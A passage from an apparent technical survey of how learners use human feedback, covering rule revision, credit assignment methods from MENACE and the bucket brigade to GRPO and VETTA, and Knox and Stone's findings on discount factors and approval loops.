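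Schlimmer and Granger found that STAGGER's accuracy depended heavily on the kind of labeling mistake. In one test, only positive cases could be mislabeled. Even when every positive case got a random label, which would make about half of them look negative, STAGGER still formed an accurate description of the target. Its accuracy was much worse when both positive and negative cases were subject to random labels, though Schlimmer and Granger still call it reasonable.

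An operator who sometimes scolds correct actions but never praises wrong ones would produce the easier kind of error. Late button presses would produce the harder kind, because a delayed "good" or "bad" can be assigned to any action.

In another test, the target changed twice. STAGGER first had to learn "small and red", then "green or circular", then "medium or large". Its accuracy fell immediately after each change and then recovered, and it found each new rule explicitly. With more than four times as much training on each target, it recovered much more slowly. Schlimmer and Granger consider this realistic, since animals also find it harder to revise what they have learned after long training. But an owner who has trained an assistant for a year may not want it to adapt more slowly. TAMER's fixed step size avoids this delay by giving recent signals more weight, though it also makes TAMER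 forget old lessons faster.

A change in the operator's wishes can look like a rule with several cases. Schlimmer and Granger give the example of a fox hunting rabbits that are white in winter and brown in summer. If the fox sees all the white rabbits before the brown ones, it should replace "white" with "brown", but if they are mixed together, it should learn "white or brown". Schlimmer and Granger therefore argue that a learner should be sensitive to the order of its examples, although researchers usually treat such sensitivity as a defect.

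STAGGER received a label for every case, including those it had predicted to be negative, so it could detect every positive case it had missed. Many learners with human operators don't get this feedback. The filing assistant, for example, would need someone to occasionally check the messages it had left in the inbox for any it should have filed.

### Adding an exception underneath

With *ripple-down rules*, the old rule stays unchanged and each objection adds an exception or an alternative. Teaching notes from the University of New South Wales use medical diagnosis as an example. The first rule concludes that every patient is normal, which is right for most people. When a doctor diagnoses disease c in a patient with symptoms a and b, the system adds the exception "if a and b, then c" and stores that patient's symptoms with the new rule.

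The filing assistant could start with "leave everything in the inbox" and grow like this:

- Leave the message in the inbox, *except*
  - if the sender is a shop and there is an order number, file under Receipts, *except*
    - if the delivery address is the office, file under Tax
  - *otherwise*, if the sender is the accountant, file under Tax.

The owner's first correction, about a bookshop order, led to the Receipts rule. The second was about a letter from the accountant. The rule hadn't applied to the letter, so the assistant added an alternative beside the rule. The third was about a printer the owner had bought for the office. The rule had applied but produced the wrong answer, so the assistant added an exception beneath it.

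The assistant finds the exception's condition by discrimination, comparing the printer order with the bookshop order stored with the Receipts rule. Here it picks the delivery address. When the values are numbers, the notes suggest choosing one in between. For example, if one patient is 20 years old and the other is 40, the condition could be "over 30".

This limits the damage from a correction. The office exception can affect only messages that the Receipts rule would otherwise have filed. Any of those messages that don't meet the new condition, such as the bookshop order, still go to Receipts.

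But the exception can itself be too broad. The assistant stores only the message that led to each rule, not every message the rule later handled correctly. If the assistant had also filed orders for novels delivered to the office under Receipts, and the owner had approved, the exception would now wrongly send similar orders to Tax. The exception's condition can also be arbitrary. In one of UNSW's examples, the stored patient has symptoms a, f and g, and a new patient with only f and g has a different disease. The resulting exception applies whenever a is absent, although one pair of patients is little evidence that a matters.

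A mistaken objection can usually be repaired by adding another exception beneath the wrong one. This fails if the same message comes up again, because nothing distinguishes it from the stored case. Someone would then have to edit the rule itself.

The method also needs corrections, not just verdicts. In UNSW's example, the doctor supplies the correct diagnosis each time.

### Turning comments into written rules

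A language model can use rules written in ordinary sentences, and another model can write those rules from people's comments. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues, 2026) presents such a system for reviewers who attach comments to particular passages in a draft. The system produces a *rubric*, a list of criteria. Each criterion specifies when to comment, what concern to raise and where the criterion stops applying, and includes examples from past comments.

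The system repeats a cycle much like the one in the early rule-learning programs:

1. A language model writes a first rubric from a set of existing comments.
2. Another uses the rubric to predict what the reviewer would say about each marked passage, and names the criteria it used.
3. A third compares the prediction with the real comment, scores it from 0 to 10 and explains the score.
4. A fourth revises the rubric. It can add a missing criterion, split one that is too broad, clarify when a criterion applies, or merge and remove duplicates.

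The criteria named in the second step help with assigning blame, because the revising model can trace each bad prediction to the criteria that led to it. The system also doesn't depend on a fixed list of features, because a language model can write a new condition in words.

Yoshida and colleagues tested the rubrics on new documents in nine tasks. Two used real comments, on research proposals and on essays. For the other seven, a language model wrote the documents, and the comments followed existing rubrics. The table gives average scores over five runs.

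| Method | Research proposals | Essays | All nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closest past comment | 0.71 | 3.01 | 1.58 |
| Language model, no rubric | 3.00 | 7.98 | 2.90 |
| Language model with three similar past examples | 3.05 | 8.39 | 3.97 |
| First rubric | 3.21 | 8.54 | 4.66 |
| Revised rubric | 3.42 | 8.71 | 4.93 |

Retrieving the closest past comment did worse than using no rubric, as one would expect of a method tied to cases already seen. General criteria did better than stored examples. But most of the improvement came from the tasks with constructed comments, where the revised rubric raised the average by about 2.4 points over no rubric. On the two tasks with real comments, it raised the average by about 0.6. A rubric is presumably easier to recover from comments derived from one than from comments by reviewers who may never have had explicit criteria.

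Most of the benefit came from the first rubric. Revision added 0.27 points on average, including 0.15 from showing the revising model which criteria had produced which comment. On two of the constructed tasks, in education and materials science, the final rubric scored lower than the first, by 0.01 and 0.12. These differences are well within the variation between runs, so they are not good evidence that revision made those rubrics too narrow.

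The test is less informative about rubrics that are too broad. It always gave the system the passage the reviewer had commented on, so the system only had to predict the comment. A criterion could therefore score well by producing the right comments on those passages, even if it would lead an assistant that chose its own passages to criticize dozens the reviewer was happy with.

Contradictions are also hard to see in these scores. When several comments concern the same passage, Yoshida and colleagues treat each as a separate example. If one reviewer wants more detail and another wants less, no single prediction can match both. The revising model could write a criterion for each reviewer, but deciding when each applies would require a difference between the situations. If the reviewers just disagree, a more detailed condition can only hide the conflict.

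## Tracing credit and blame through a chain of decisions

Before a learner can weaken or narrow a rule, it must work out which rule to change. That is easy when the filing assistant moves one message and its owner presses "bad" on the notice. But suppose the owner asks for a monthly expense report. The assistant searches the mailbox for receipts, reads the amounts, converts foreign currencies, adds everything up and writes a summary. The owner sees that the total is too high and presses "bad". The assistant made only one mistake in about forty decisions, which was to count a hotel booking and the hotel's invoice as two expenses, but the signal doesn't identify that decision.

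The most recent decision is usually a poor guess at what caused the outcome. Grefenstette (1988) points out in *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* that the chess move just before checkmate isn't normally the one that lost the game. A learner can try to find the wrong decision and change only that, but this takes more information than a single button press contains. Alternatively, it can adjust every decision in the run slightly and rely on more runs to separate the good decisions from the bad.

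### Comparing the run with a correct one

Most early rule-learning programs compared their rules' behavior to an *ideal trace*, the record of a correct run, and stopped at the first difference. As Bundy and colleagues explain, the rules that fired before that point count as successes, and the rule that fired there has made an error of commission.

| Step | What the assistant did | Ideal trace | Result |
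|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Found the booking and the invoice | Same | Success |
| 2 | Counted both | Counted only the invoice | Error |
| 3 | Converted two amounts | Converted one amount | Not judged |
| 4 | Added up the amounts | Same | Not judged |

Step 3 also differs from the ideal trace, but converting two amounts was correct once the assistant had counted both. After the first difference, the two runs are in different situations, so comparing them no longer shows which rules are faulty.

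An ideal trace is hard to get, because an owner who writes one out has done most of the task by hand. Mitchell's LEX, the program that learned to solve integrals, made its own. It searched for the most efficient solution it could find, kept the steps that led to it and discarded the other branches. But its time and memory were limited, so it sometimes missed the most efficient solution and treated a good step as a mistake. It explored the rejected steps further before changing any rules, which reduced this risk but didn't remove it.

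An operator with two buttons could support a similar method. The assistant could store an expense report that the owner had approved, then compare it with a later one that the owner rejected. This would work best for tasks with only one sensible order of steps. If the assistant read the train tickets first in one month and the hotel invoices first in the next, it would attribute the rejection to that harmless difference and never reach the real mistake.

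### Walking back from a wrong conclusion

Ehud Shapiro's Model Inference System built logic programs from examples. When the operator rejected a conclusion, the system used *contradiction backtracing*: it started from that conclusion and asked yes-or-no questions about the steps behind it. It did not need an ideal trace.

Bundy and colleagues demonstrate the method on "The dog chases a balls". The program has two rules and two facts:

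- Rule 1: if you want to describe an event, and X is its object, describe X.
- Rule 2: if you want to describe X, and X is the object of an event, put "a" before X.
- The program wants to describe event 2.
- The balls are the object of event 2.

Together these imply that "a" goes before "balls". The program has recorded how it reached that conclusion, so it can go back through the record.

| Question | Operator's answer | What the program can infer |
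|---|---|---|
| Does "a" go before "balls"? | No | A rule or fact behind this is false |
| Should it describe event 2? | Yes | This fact is correct |
| Are the balls the object of event 2? | Yes | This fact is correct |
| Should it describe the balls? | Yes | Rule 1 gave a correct result |

That leaves rule 2, which must be wrong because both of its conditions were true and its conclusion was false. The program has also identified the case in which the rule failed, which discrimination needs in order to add the condition "X is singular". If the operator had answered "no" to the last question, rule 1 would have been at fault, because it would have drawn a false conclusion from true conditions.

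The operator does not need to know the rules. Each question concerns one statement, such as whether to describe these balls, and the number of questions is limited because the program's record is finite. But if each of fifty rules depends only on the one before it, a program that works back from the end may have to ask about nearly all of them. Asking about the middle of the chain first, then about the middle of whichever half contains the fault, and so on, would take about six questions.

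A wrong answer from the operator can make the program blame a rule that didn't cause the error, and nothing in the procedure reveals the mistake. The method also can't find a rule that is true but unhelpful. Bundy and colleagues give the example of a rule that replaces a sum with the same sum, which is correct but makes the program repeat itself forever. Similarly, if the assistant opened every receipt three times and still got the right total, the owner would have no false conclusion to reject. An ideal trace would expose this fault. Backtracing also needs conclusions that the program can state and the operator can judge, which a neural network's weights don't supply.

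### Changing every move in the game

In the early 1960s the British researcher Donald Michie built MENACE, a machine that learned noughts and crosses without identifying which moves were mistakes. He made it from about 300 matchboxes, one for each position that might arise. Each box contained coloured beads, and each colour stood for a square. To make a move, Michie took the box for the current position and drew a bead at random.

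He changed the boxes only when the game was over. After a win, he returned each drawn bead to its box and added three more of the same colour. After a draw, he returned each bead and added one more of its colour. After a loss, he left the drawn beads out. The signal was the game's result, so nobody had to judge individual moves.

Suppose MENACE opens in the centre, fails to block its opponent's row two moves later and loses. The centre opening loses a bead too, although it was a good move. Playing many games corrects this if the centre does better than other openings overall. With four wins, three draws and three losses in ten games, the centre would gain 12 + 3 − 3 = 12 beads. A worse opening with two wins, two draws and six losses would gain only 2.

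Michie also protected early moves by giving them more beads. The opening box started with four beads for each of its three possible moves, while boxes for MENACE's fourth move had one for each. A single loss reduces the probability of the chosen opening from 33% to 27%. In a fourth-move box, a loss removes the only bead for the chosen square, so MENACE never makes that move from that position again. A loss therefore affects late moves more than early ones, and after a late move MENACE has less chance to make another mistake before the game ends.

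Some rule-based programs used numbers in much the same way. Grefenstette calls his version the *profit-sharing plan*. The program records every rule that acts during a run, and when the reward arrives, it updates each of them by

new strength = old strength − b × old strength + b × reward,

where b is a fraction such as 0.1. A rule with a strength of 100 in a run that earns 500 rises to 100 − 10 + 50 = 140. Over many runs, its strength approaches the average reward of the runs in which it acted, with recent runs counting more.

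### The bucket brigade

John Holland wanted a method that didn't require a record of the whole run. In his *bucket brigade*, each rule passes some of its strength to the rule that acted before it. Holland (1985), in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm*, compares the rules to middlemen in an economy. A rule gives up strength to the rule that set up a situation it can use, and gains strength overall only if the rules that act after it pass back more than it gave up.

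In a simple version, each decision has three steps:

1. Every rule that matches the situation bids a fixed share of its strength.
2. The highest bidder acts and pays its bid to the rule that acted before it.
3. If a reward arrives, the rule that has just acted collects it.

Suppose rule A finds the receipts, rule B reads the amounts and rule C writes the summary. All three start at a strength of 100 and bid 10%. The owner approves every report, and each approval adds 50 to C's strength. A has no predecessor, so the strength it bids is lost.

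| After run | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| 2 | 100 | 104 | 176 |
| 3 | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| 10 | 128.1 | 205.6 | 360.5 |
| 30 | 335.5 | 426.5 | 483.0 |
| 60 | 478.8 | 494.5 | 499.3 |

In run 1, C pays 10 and earns 50. B pays 10 to A and receives 10 from C, so it breaks even. In run 2, C's bid has risen to 14, so B gains 4. A first benefits in run 3, when B's bid reaches 10.4. All three strengths approach 500, where C's payment of 10% equals its income of 50. Grefenstette proves more generally that if a chain of rules settles down, all its rules have the same strength.

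Early rules take a long time to get there. C passes 300, the halfway point, in run 7, B in run 17 and A in run 27, so each step back adds about ten runs. The first rule in a chain of fifty would gain nothing until run 50 and would need close to 500 runs to get halfway. Few owners would approve that many expense reports to teach an assistant where to look for receipts. Until credit arrives, a useful first rule has no advantage over a useless rival that started with the same strength.

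Disapproval also spreads slowly. Suppose all three rules have settled at a strength of 500. Receipts then move to a new folder that A doesn't search, so A finds the wrong ones and C's reward drops to zero. C drops to 450 after the first failure, while A and B stay the same. B drops to 495 after the second, and A drops to 499.5 after the third. By then C has lost more than a quarter of its strength, even though only A is faulty and C correctly summarized the receipts it was given.

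Holland accepts that credit needs about n runs to travel back n steps, but argues that a "bridging" rule can shorten the delay. In his example of a plan for going home, the detailed steps vary with where the car is parked and which errands come first, but a general "going home" rule can stay active throughout. This rule receives part of the reward on arrival, and at the start of the second trip it passes credit to the rule that started it, however many steps come in between. This works only if the system already has a general rule that recognizes the whole activity.

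In *Hierarchical Credit Allocation in a Classifier System*, Wilson (1987) also thought the bucket brigade might not strengthen long sequences enough. He proposed a hierarchy of modules to keep each chain short even when the complete sequence was long. Grefenstette illustrates this with a restaurant visit, where one chain covers entering, getting a table and eating, and another covers finding and opening the door.

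In Holland's system, a more specific rule makes a higher bid, so an exception usually beats the broad rule it corrects. The broad rule then doesn't act or pay its bid. If "shop orders go in Receipts" is wrong for office purchases, a narrower rule for office purchases prevents the mistake and keeps the broad rule from losing strength over it.

### Praise for a step that leads to a loss

The bucket brigade can also credit a bad decision, and more runs don't necessarily correct this. Grefenstette constructed an example with ten states, which he compares to the end of a game of Othello. One rule, the finishing rule, can act in two positions, leading to a clear win worth 1,000 in one and a loss worth 0 in the other. From one starting position, the program has to choose between a move towards that losing position and a move towards a narrow win worth 300.

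After 1,000 games, the bucket brigade had given the move towards the loss a strength of 644, and the move towards the narrow win only 300. The finishing rule had gained a lot of strength from its clear wins, and it passed some of it to any rule that acted before it, including the one that led to the loss. Under profit sharing, the losing move's strength fell to 4. The program with profit sharing earned an average of 628 per game and the one with the bucket brigade 526, out of a best possible average of 650.

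Part of the problem is that the finishing rule covers two positions that need different treatment. Adding a condition would split it into separate rules for the winning and losing positions, each with its own strength, so credit from the wins would no longer reach the losing move. A learner may therefore need narrower rules before it can trace blame accurately, even though it needs accurate blame to know which rule to narrow.

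Grefenstette also tested the methods on a larger problem with eight decisions per run, in which the programs had to create their own rules. Random moves earned an average of 250, and perfect ones would have earned 1,000. The final rules earned 468 with the bucket brigade and 632 with profit sharing. He warns that this comparison isn't conclusive, because it depends on settings that nobody had much experience tuning. But *Hierarchical Chunking in Classifier Systems* also states that profit sharing typically performs clearly better, while the bucket brigade needs less memory.

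His best program, RUDI, used both and earned 943. It chose its moves by profit-sharing strength. It used the bucket brigade's strengths to find rules that worked together, because rules in the same chain tend to end up with similar values. When it combined parts of two successful rule sets into a new one, it kept those rules together.

Profit sharing can misassign blame when a human operator gives feedback partway through a task. Each reward ends one run and starts the next, and a rule gets no credit or blame for anything that happens after its run ends. In chess, the natural run is a whole game. But if the owner praises the assistant for finding all the receipts and later rejects the total, the early search rules have already received their share of the credit and get none of the blame. That is fair if the search worked correctly, but not if it also turned up the duplicate that caused the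 error.

### Crediting the last second

Knox and Stone argue that an attentive operator removes most of this problem. The operator can see a mistake as it happens and respond moments later, so the learner never has to trace a signal back through the whole task. TAMER, their method of predicting the operator's signal, therefore only has to determine which of the last few actions a signal refers to. In their experience, people can judge individual actions when they come several seconds apart, but not when there are several per second.

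For faster tasks, TAMER uses a probability distribution over human reaction times. It assumes that each signal refers to one action, and it gives every recent action credit equal to the probability that the operator meant that one. In the hill-climbing task, the car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. If a signal arrives just as an action ends, the credit is:

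| When the action took place | Overlap with 0.2–0.6 s | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–0.15 s ago | 0 s | 0 |
| 0.15–0.30 s ago | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| 0.30–0.45 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| 0.45–0.60 s ago | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

TAMER combines the features of these actions in those proportions, predicts the signal from the mixture and uses the error to correct its weights. If the operator disapproved only of the action taken 0.30 to 0.45 seconds ago, the action before it receives just as much blame, even if it was right. Knox and Stone admit that feedback will sometimes not target a single action, but they expect the effects to be small because the credit is already spread over several actions. The correct action will also receive praise at other times, when a good action follows it.

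COACH, which treats the signal as feedback on the learner's usual behaviour, handles delays in two ways. The simpler one, *delay correction*, assigns a signal to the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. On the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues set this delay to 6 steps, or 0.198 seconds, which covers only the fastest reactions.

COACH uses an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent decisions. At each step, it multiplies the old trace by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds the adjustment that would make the action from 6 steps ago more likely. When a signal arrives, COACH multiplies the whole trace by it, so praise makes all the recorded decisions more likely and blame makes them less likely, with older ones changing less.

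The robot had two traces, one for signals of +1 and −1 and one for a signal of +4. The first used λ = 0.95. With a decision every 33 milliseconds, a decision's weight halved in about 0.45 seconds. The second used λ = 0.9999, so the weight took nearly four minutes to halve. The trainer could therefore approve or disapprove of what the robot had just done, or reward everything it had done recently. When the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder, a single +4 strengthened the turn, the approach and the stop.

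There was no −4, so the trainer could praise a long sequence of decisions but not condemn one. This seems sensible, because even at the end of a two-minute session, the first decision would still have had about 70% of its original weight. A "bad" on that scale would have penalized most of the session's good decisions along with the mistake.

Even the short trace puts a lot of blame on steps that don't deserve it. Suppose the robot drives correctly for several seconds, then makes ten wrong decisions in a row over a third of a second. If the trainer presses −1 exactly 0.198 seconds after the last of them, the ten wrong decisions receive 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of the total weight. The other 60% falls on the correct driving before them. If the trainer takes 0.8 seconds to react, about 60% of the weight falls on decisions made after the one the trainer meant.

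This does less harm than the percentages suggest, because a robot that decides thirty times a second usually repeats the same action for a while. The harm is greatest when the robot changes what it is doing. The operator could also repair some of the damage by praising the correct driving the next time it occurs, but an operator who believes a "bad" affects only the mistake has no reason to.

### Blame in long language-model tasks

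A language model working as an *agent* acts in turns. In each turn it writes a message or calls a tool, such as a search engine or a program that runs code, then reads the result. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on credit assignment for language models and gives typical lengths. A solution to an easy maths problem takes about 500 tokens, and a hard competition problem can take more than 30,000. Agents often work for 10 to more than 100 turns and produce hundreds of thousands of tokens. In one set-up for fixing software, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens.

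Many of these models learn from one signal at the end of each attempt. In a common method called GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each result with the group's average, then applies the difference to every token in that attempt. Michie did something close to this with his matchboxes, and GRPO has the same fault on a much larger scale. If a wrong tool call in turn 3 ruins a run, dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty, as Zhang points out. If the run succeeds despite the bad call, that call receives the same reward as everything else.

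One remedy is to score individual turns. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method called MT-GRPO, which credits an early turn for its own quality, such as how useful a search was, and for a share of the final result. Credit for later turns depends more on the result alone. *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure* (2025) also treats each turn as an action with its own reward. An operator could provide these scores, but would have to make 64 judgments in a run of 64 turns.

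A learner can avoid this by training a second network to predict the final reward from the situation before each turn, and judging each turn by how much the prediction changes. With a discount factor of 0.95, a turn that earns no reward and lowers the prediction from 0.6 to 0.2 gets a value of 0.95 × 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.41. If the predictions are accurate, the turn gets the blame without later steps having to pass it back over many runs. Grefenstette had already noted that the bucket brigade is closely related to this family of methods, known as temporal-difference learning.

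Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *VETTA*, combined credit for turns with credit for the tokens inside them. Their formula is

credit for a token = advantage of its turn + α × (the token's advantage − the average for tokens in that turn),

where α sets how much differences between tokens count. Suppose a turn has an advantage of −0.4, and three tokens in it have advantages of 0.1, −0.5 and −0.2. Their average is −0.2, so with α = 1 they receive −0.1, −0.7 and −0.4. The turn as a whole keeps its average of −0.4, but most of the blame falls on the second token.

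Chen and colleagues compared this with other methods on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, and ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks. They trained a model with 3 billion weights for Sokoban and one with 7 billion for ScienceWorld. The table gives the percentage of tasks each method completed.

| Where the credit goes | Sokoban, rare rewards | Sokoban, frequent rewards | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
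| Whole run (GRPO) | 28.7 | 60.9 | 38.1 |
| Each token | 35.4 | 29.2 | 40.6 |
| Each turn | 78.1 | 78.7 | 50.7 |
| Turns and tokens (VETTA) | 84.9 | 80.7 | 52.2 |

Most of the improvement comes from judging turns. Distinguishing between tokens as well added another 1.5 to 7 points. Frequent rewards more than doubled GRPO's success on Sokoban but made almost no difference to the method that judged turns, which suggests that good credit assignment can partly make up for rare feedback. The comparison isn't a pure test, because GRPO also lacks the network that predicts rewards.

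Finer credit doesn't always improve results. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, a smaller model succeeded in 67.4% of tasks with token credit and 59.8% with turn credit. Adding the two together lowered the success rate to 55.0%, while VETTA's formula raised it to 72.8%. Chen and colleagues subtract the average because otherwise both parts shift the credit for the whole turn. Their rewards came from the benchmarks' own scoring. With an operator, the network would have to learn to predict verdicts instead, and those would be less consistent.

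### Predicting a result and causing it

A network that predicts rewards can still be wrong about which turn caused the result. Zhang shows that sometimes you can't even tell from a log of past runs whether an action helped or did harm. Suppose an assistant searches an archive in half its runs, for a reason missing from the log, and every run succeeds. Two explanations fit the log perfectly. Searching may have been essential in the runs where the assistant searched, or it may have been unnecessary there and would have ruined the other runs.

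The direct way to test a decision's effect is to go back to the moment before it, try another action and compare the average results. Zhang proves that this comparison measures the effect, as long as everything else starts from the same state and follows the same procedure. That requires giving the model the same text and restoring the files, websites and accounts it was using. A test program can usually do this, but an assistant that has emailed its owner's accountant cannot unsend the email.

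### Correcting one turn with a written hint

Sometimes the faulty turn is obvious. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's description of its coding model, gives an example. During a long task, the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist and gets the error "Tool not found". It then makes hundreds of valid tool calls and finishes the job. The one failed call has almost no effect on the final reward, so training does little to correct the mistake.

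Cursor's remedy is *targeted textual feedback*:

1. Choose the turn where the model should have done better.
2. Insert a short hint before it, such as a reminder that lists the available tools.
3. Calculate the probabilities the model gives to each token with the hint in place.
4. Change the model so that, without the hint, its probabilities for that turn move towards those.

The model is thus its own teacher, and the teacher's only advantage is the hint. Training on the final reward continues at the same time. Cursor used the method for tool errors, coding style and communication.

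*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) presents a closely related method, SDPO, in which the teacher sees extra information such as a verified solution. According to *DemoPSD* (2026), SDPO measures the gap between student and teacher at each token with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the sum of p × ln(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the student's probability without the extra information and q is the teacher's probability with it. SDPO then trains the student to reduce the total gap and keeps the teacher fixed, so that the teacher doesn't drift towards the student and ignore the extra information.

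Suppose the model gives the missing tool a probability of 0.5, the right tool 0.3 and everything else 0.2, and a hint changes these to 0.02, 0.85 and 0.13. Treating "everything else" as one option, the divergence is about 1.38. At a token where the hint changes nothing, the divergence is zero, so there is nothing to correct. A single hint can therefore distribute blame among the tokens in a turn without anyone having to give each token a numerical score.

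Cursor doesn't report how well this works by itself. The closest evidence is Wang and colleagues' test with simulated users, in which an assistant learned faster from verdicts and hints together than from either alone. That result supports Cursor's decision to keep the overall reward, but the test used short conversations about style, not tasks with hundreds of tool calls.

An operator's written comments could supply the hints. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) observes that a model can often correct its answer after reading a critique, and trains the model to give the better answer on the first attempt, without a critique.

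Someone or something still has to find the turn that needs the hint, and an error may appear later than the turn where it began. Suppose the model plans in turn 3 to use a missing tool, then tries to use it in turn 40. A hint in turn 40 teaches the model to ignore a bad plan, but not to stop writing one. An ideal trace would have first differed from this one in turn 3.

*Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of methods that compare student and teacher one token at a time, because they ignore how early choices lead to the situations where the two later disagree. It also proves that moving a student towards a teacher that earns more reward on average doesn't necessarily improve the student. Its method, DistIL, passes later disagreements back to the decisions that led to them, so a disagreement at turn 40 can also change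 what the model writes at turn 3.

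## How far ahead a learner should count future approval

A learner that can pass credit back to earlier decisions can also plan ahead to collect approval. When the filing assistant prepares an expense report, it could take each step because its owner is likely to approve of that step, or because the step will lead to the most approval over the whole job. With a discount factor of 0, the assistant considers only its owner's verdict on its next action. At 0.99, a "good" fifty steps away still counts about 60% as much as an immediate one.

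Designers who write a reward function by hand rarely use a discount factor below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) were the first to point out that systems trained by people tended to use lower ones, such as 0.7 for Cobot, 0.75 for a robot that learned to cook, and 0 for their own TAMER. The highest was 0.99, for a prosthesis controller, but it made 200 decisions a second, so a reward one second away counted only about 13% as much as an immediate one. Knox and Stone set out to discover whether there was a good reason for the lower values.

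### Why praise can keep a learner from finishing

Suppose a robot stands five steps from its charger, and reaching the charger ends the task. Its owner gives +1 for every step towards the charger and −0.5 for every step away. To value a plan, the robot multiplies each reward by the discount factor once for every step of delay, then adds the results.

| Discount factor | Walk to the charger | Step forward and back from the start | Walk four steps, then step back and forward |
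|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| 0.99 | 4.9 | 25.4 | 27.6 |

The plans in the last two columns go on forever. At a discount factor of 0.99, one step forward and one step back earn 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505, and repeating them forever earns 0.505 ÷ (1 − 0.99²) = 25.4. Walking to the charger earns at most 5, so the robot stays away from it. At 0.9, walking to the charger earns more than looping at the start, but walking until the charger is one step away and looping there earns even more. The robot reaches the charger only if the discount factor is below about 0.82.

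The owner could offer more for the last step, but at 0.99 that step would have to earn about 25 times as much as the others. At 1, no finite reward would be enough. Taking away a full point for each step back would break this loop, but the owner would have to do the same for every loop the robot might find.

Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* calls a loop like this a *positive circuit*. Knox and Stone expected such circuits to be common because people give more praise than blame. Ho and colleagues later found them in the feedback of nearly all the dog trainers they studied.

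To see how much damage the circuits do, Knox and Stone first reused feedback from the 19 people who had trained TAMER to drive a simulated car up a hill. They modeled each person's feedback and had a new learner treat the model's predictions as its reward. At a discount factor of 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible result: the car failed to reach the top within the 400-step limit. At 0.99, 18 of the models led to the same result. Yet for every model, the car collected more predicted approval per attempt at a discount factor of 1 than at 0. The researchers watched five of the failing cars, and all five were repeating a circuit.

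Those 19 people had trained a learner with a discount factor of 0, and they might have pressed the keys differently for one that planned ahead. So Knox and Stone had 42 people on Mechanical Turk train a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 squares, with a different discount factor for each group. The shortest route took 19 moves. The robot's program, VI-TAMER, predicts the operator's signal in the same way as TAMER, but chooses the action with the highest value of

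Ĥ(s,a) + γ × V(s′),

where Ĥ(s,a) is the predicted signal, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the square the action leads to, and V(s′) is the most discounted approval the program expects to collect from there on. If γ is 0, this is TAMER's rule. The program recalculated V for every square about 40 times per move, so bad planning is unlikely to explain the robot's failures.

Success declined as the discount factor rose. Significantly fewer robots reached the water all five times at 0.9 (p = 0.03) and at 1 (p = 0.0006) than at 0, while the group at 0.7 did not differ detectably from the group at 0. In each group, people whose robots never found the water had given more praise relative to blame than people whose robots did. At 0, everyone gave more praise than blame, but at 0.99 and 1 most people gave more blame. People seem to have adapted to the robot. One person in the 0.9 group reported that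 only the punishment key worked.

Despite this adaptation, the feedback of 35 of the 42 people still contained at least one positive circuit, including that of half the people who had given mostly blame. Each group had only 7 to 10 people, but the two experiments gave the same result with different tasks and different trainers.

### Sending the learner back to the start

The robot avoids its charger because arriving there ends the praise. Knox and Stone therefore tried a version of the maze in which reaching the water returned the robot to the start and the praise continued. They call this a *continuing* task, while an *episodic* task ends at the goal. In the charger example, a robot that returns to the start after each arrival can earn +1 on every step. With a discount factor of 0.99, those rewards have a discounted total of 100, well above the 27.6 from the best loop.

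Adding the same amount to every reward in a continuing task doesn't change which plan is best, because every plan gains equally. But in an episodic task it favours plans that take longer, so a generous operator unintentionally rewards delay.

With 107 new participants, the robots did about equally well at every discount factor below 1, and the group at 0.99 had the highest share of complete successes. According to Knox and Stone, this was the first time a learner with such a high discount factor had learned successfully from live human feedback.

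Counting approval far ahead also had benefits. The researchers started each robot that had learned the route from ten different squares off that route. With a discount factor of 0.99, 18 of 19 robots found the water from all ten. Next, the researchers blocked the route two squares before the water. Nine of the 19 robots at 0.99 found another way round, compared with one of 14 at 0.9, one of 12 at 1, and none at 0 or 0.7. A robot that has learned where the approval leads can plan a detour when a move becomes impossible, which is hard for a robot that has learned only which moves earn approval. The groups may also have seen different parts of the maze during training, so the discount factor may not account for the whole difference.

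A planner can completely recalculate a maze as small as 30 squares many times per move, but in most real tasks it has to concentrate on situations close to the present one. When Knox and Stone's program did this, the problem with praise returned. In the continuing maze at 0.99, the median robot needed 250 steps to first reach the water, compared with 70 for the complete planner. The researchers' explanation is that every square starts with a value of 0 and praise raises the value of those the robot has visited. Familiar squares then look better than unknown ones, so the robot keeps returning to them and never gets close enough to the water for its trainer to praise the last steps.

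A further experiment added a pit that sent the robot back to the start. In the episodic version, a larger share of robots reached the water at least ten times with the limited planner than with the complete one. Knox and Stone suspect that the limited planner did better because it was worse at finding positive circuits. If collecting approval is the wrong objective, being worse at it can improve a learner's performance on the task.

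They advise using a low discount factor in current applications and treating far-sighted learning in continuing tasks as a research goal.

### Making the operator look ahead

A discount factor of 0 prevents loops because the learner never adds up future approval, but it leaves the operator to think ahead. If a wall stands between the robot and its charger, the right first step may lead away from the charger, and an operator who disapproves of that step will teach the robot to stand facing the wall. With a far-sighted learner, the operator could in principle reward only the arrival and leave the route to the planner, whereas a TAMER operator has to know the route and judge the steps along it, which Knox and Stone describe as being forced to "micromanage".

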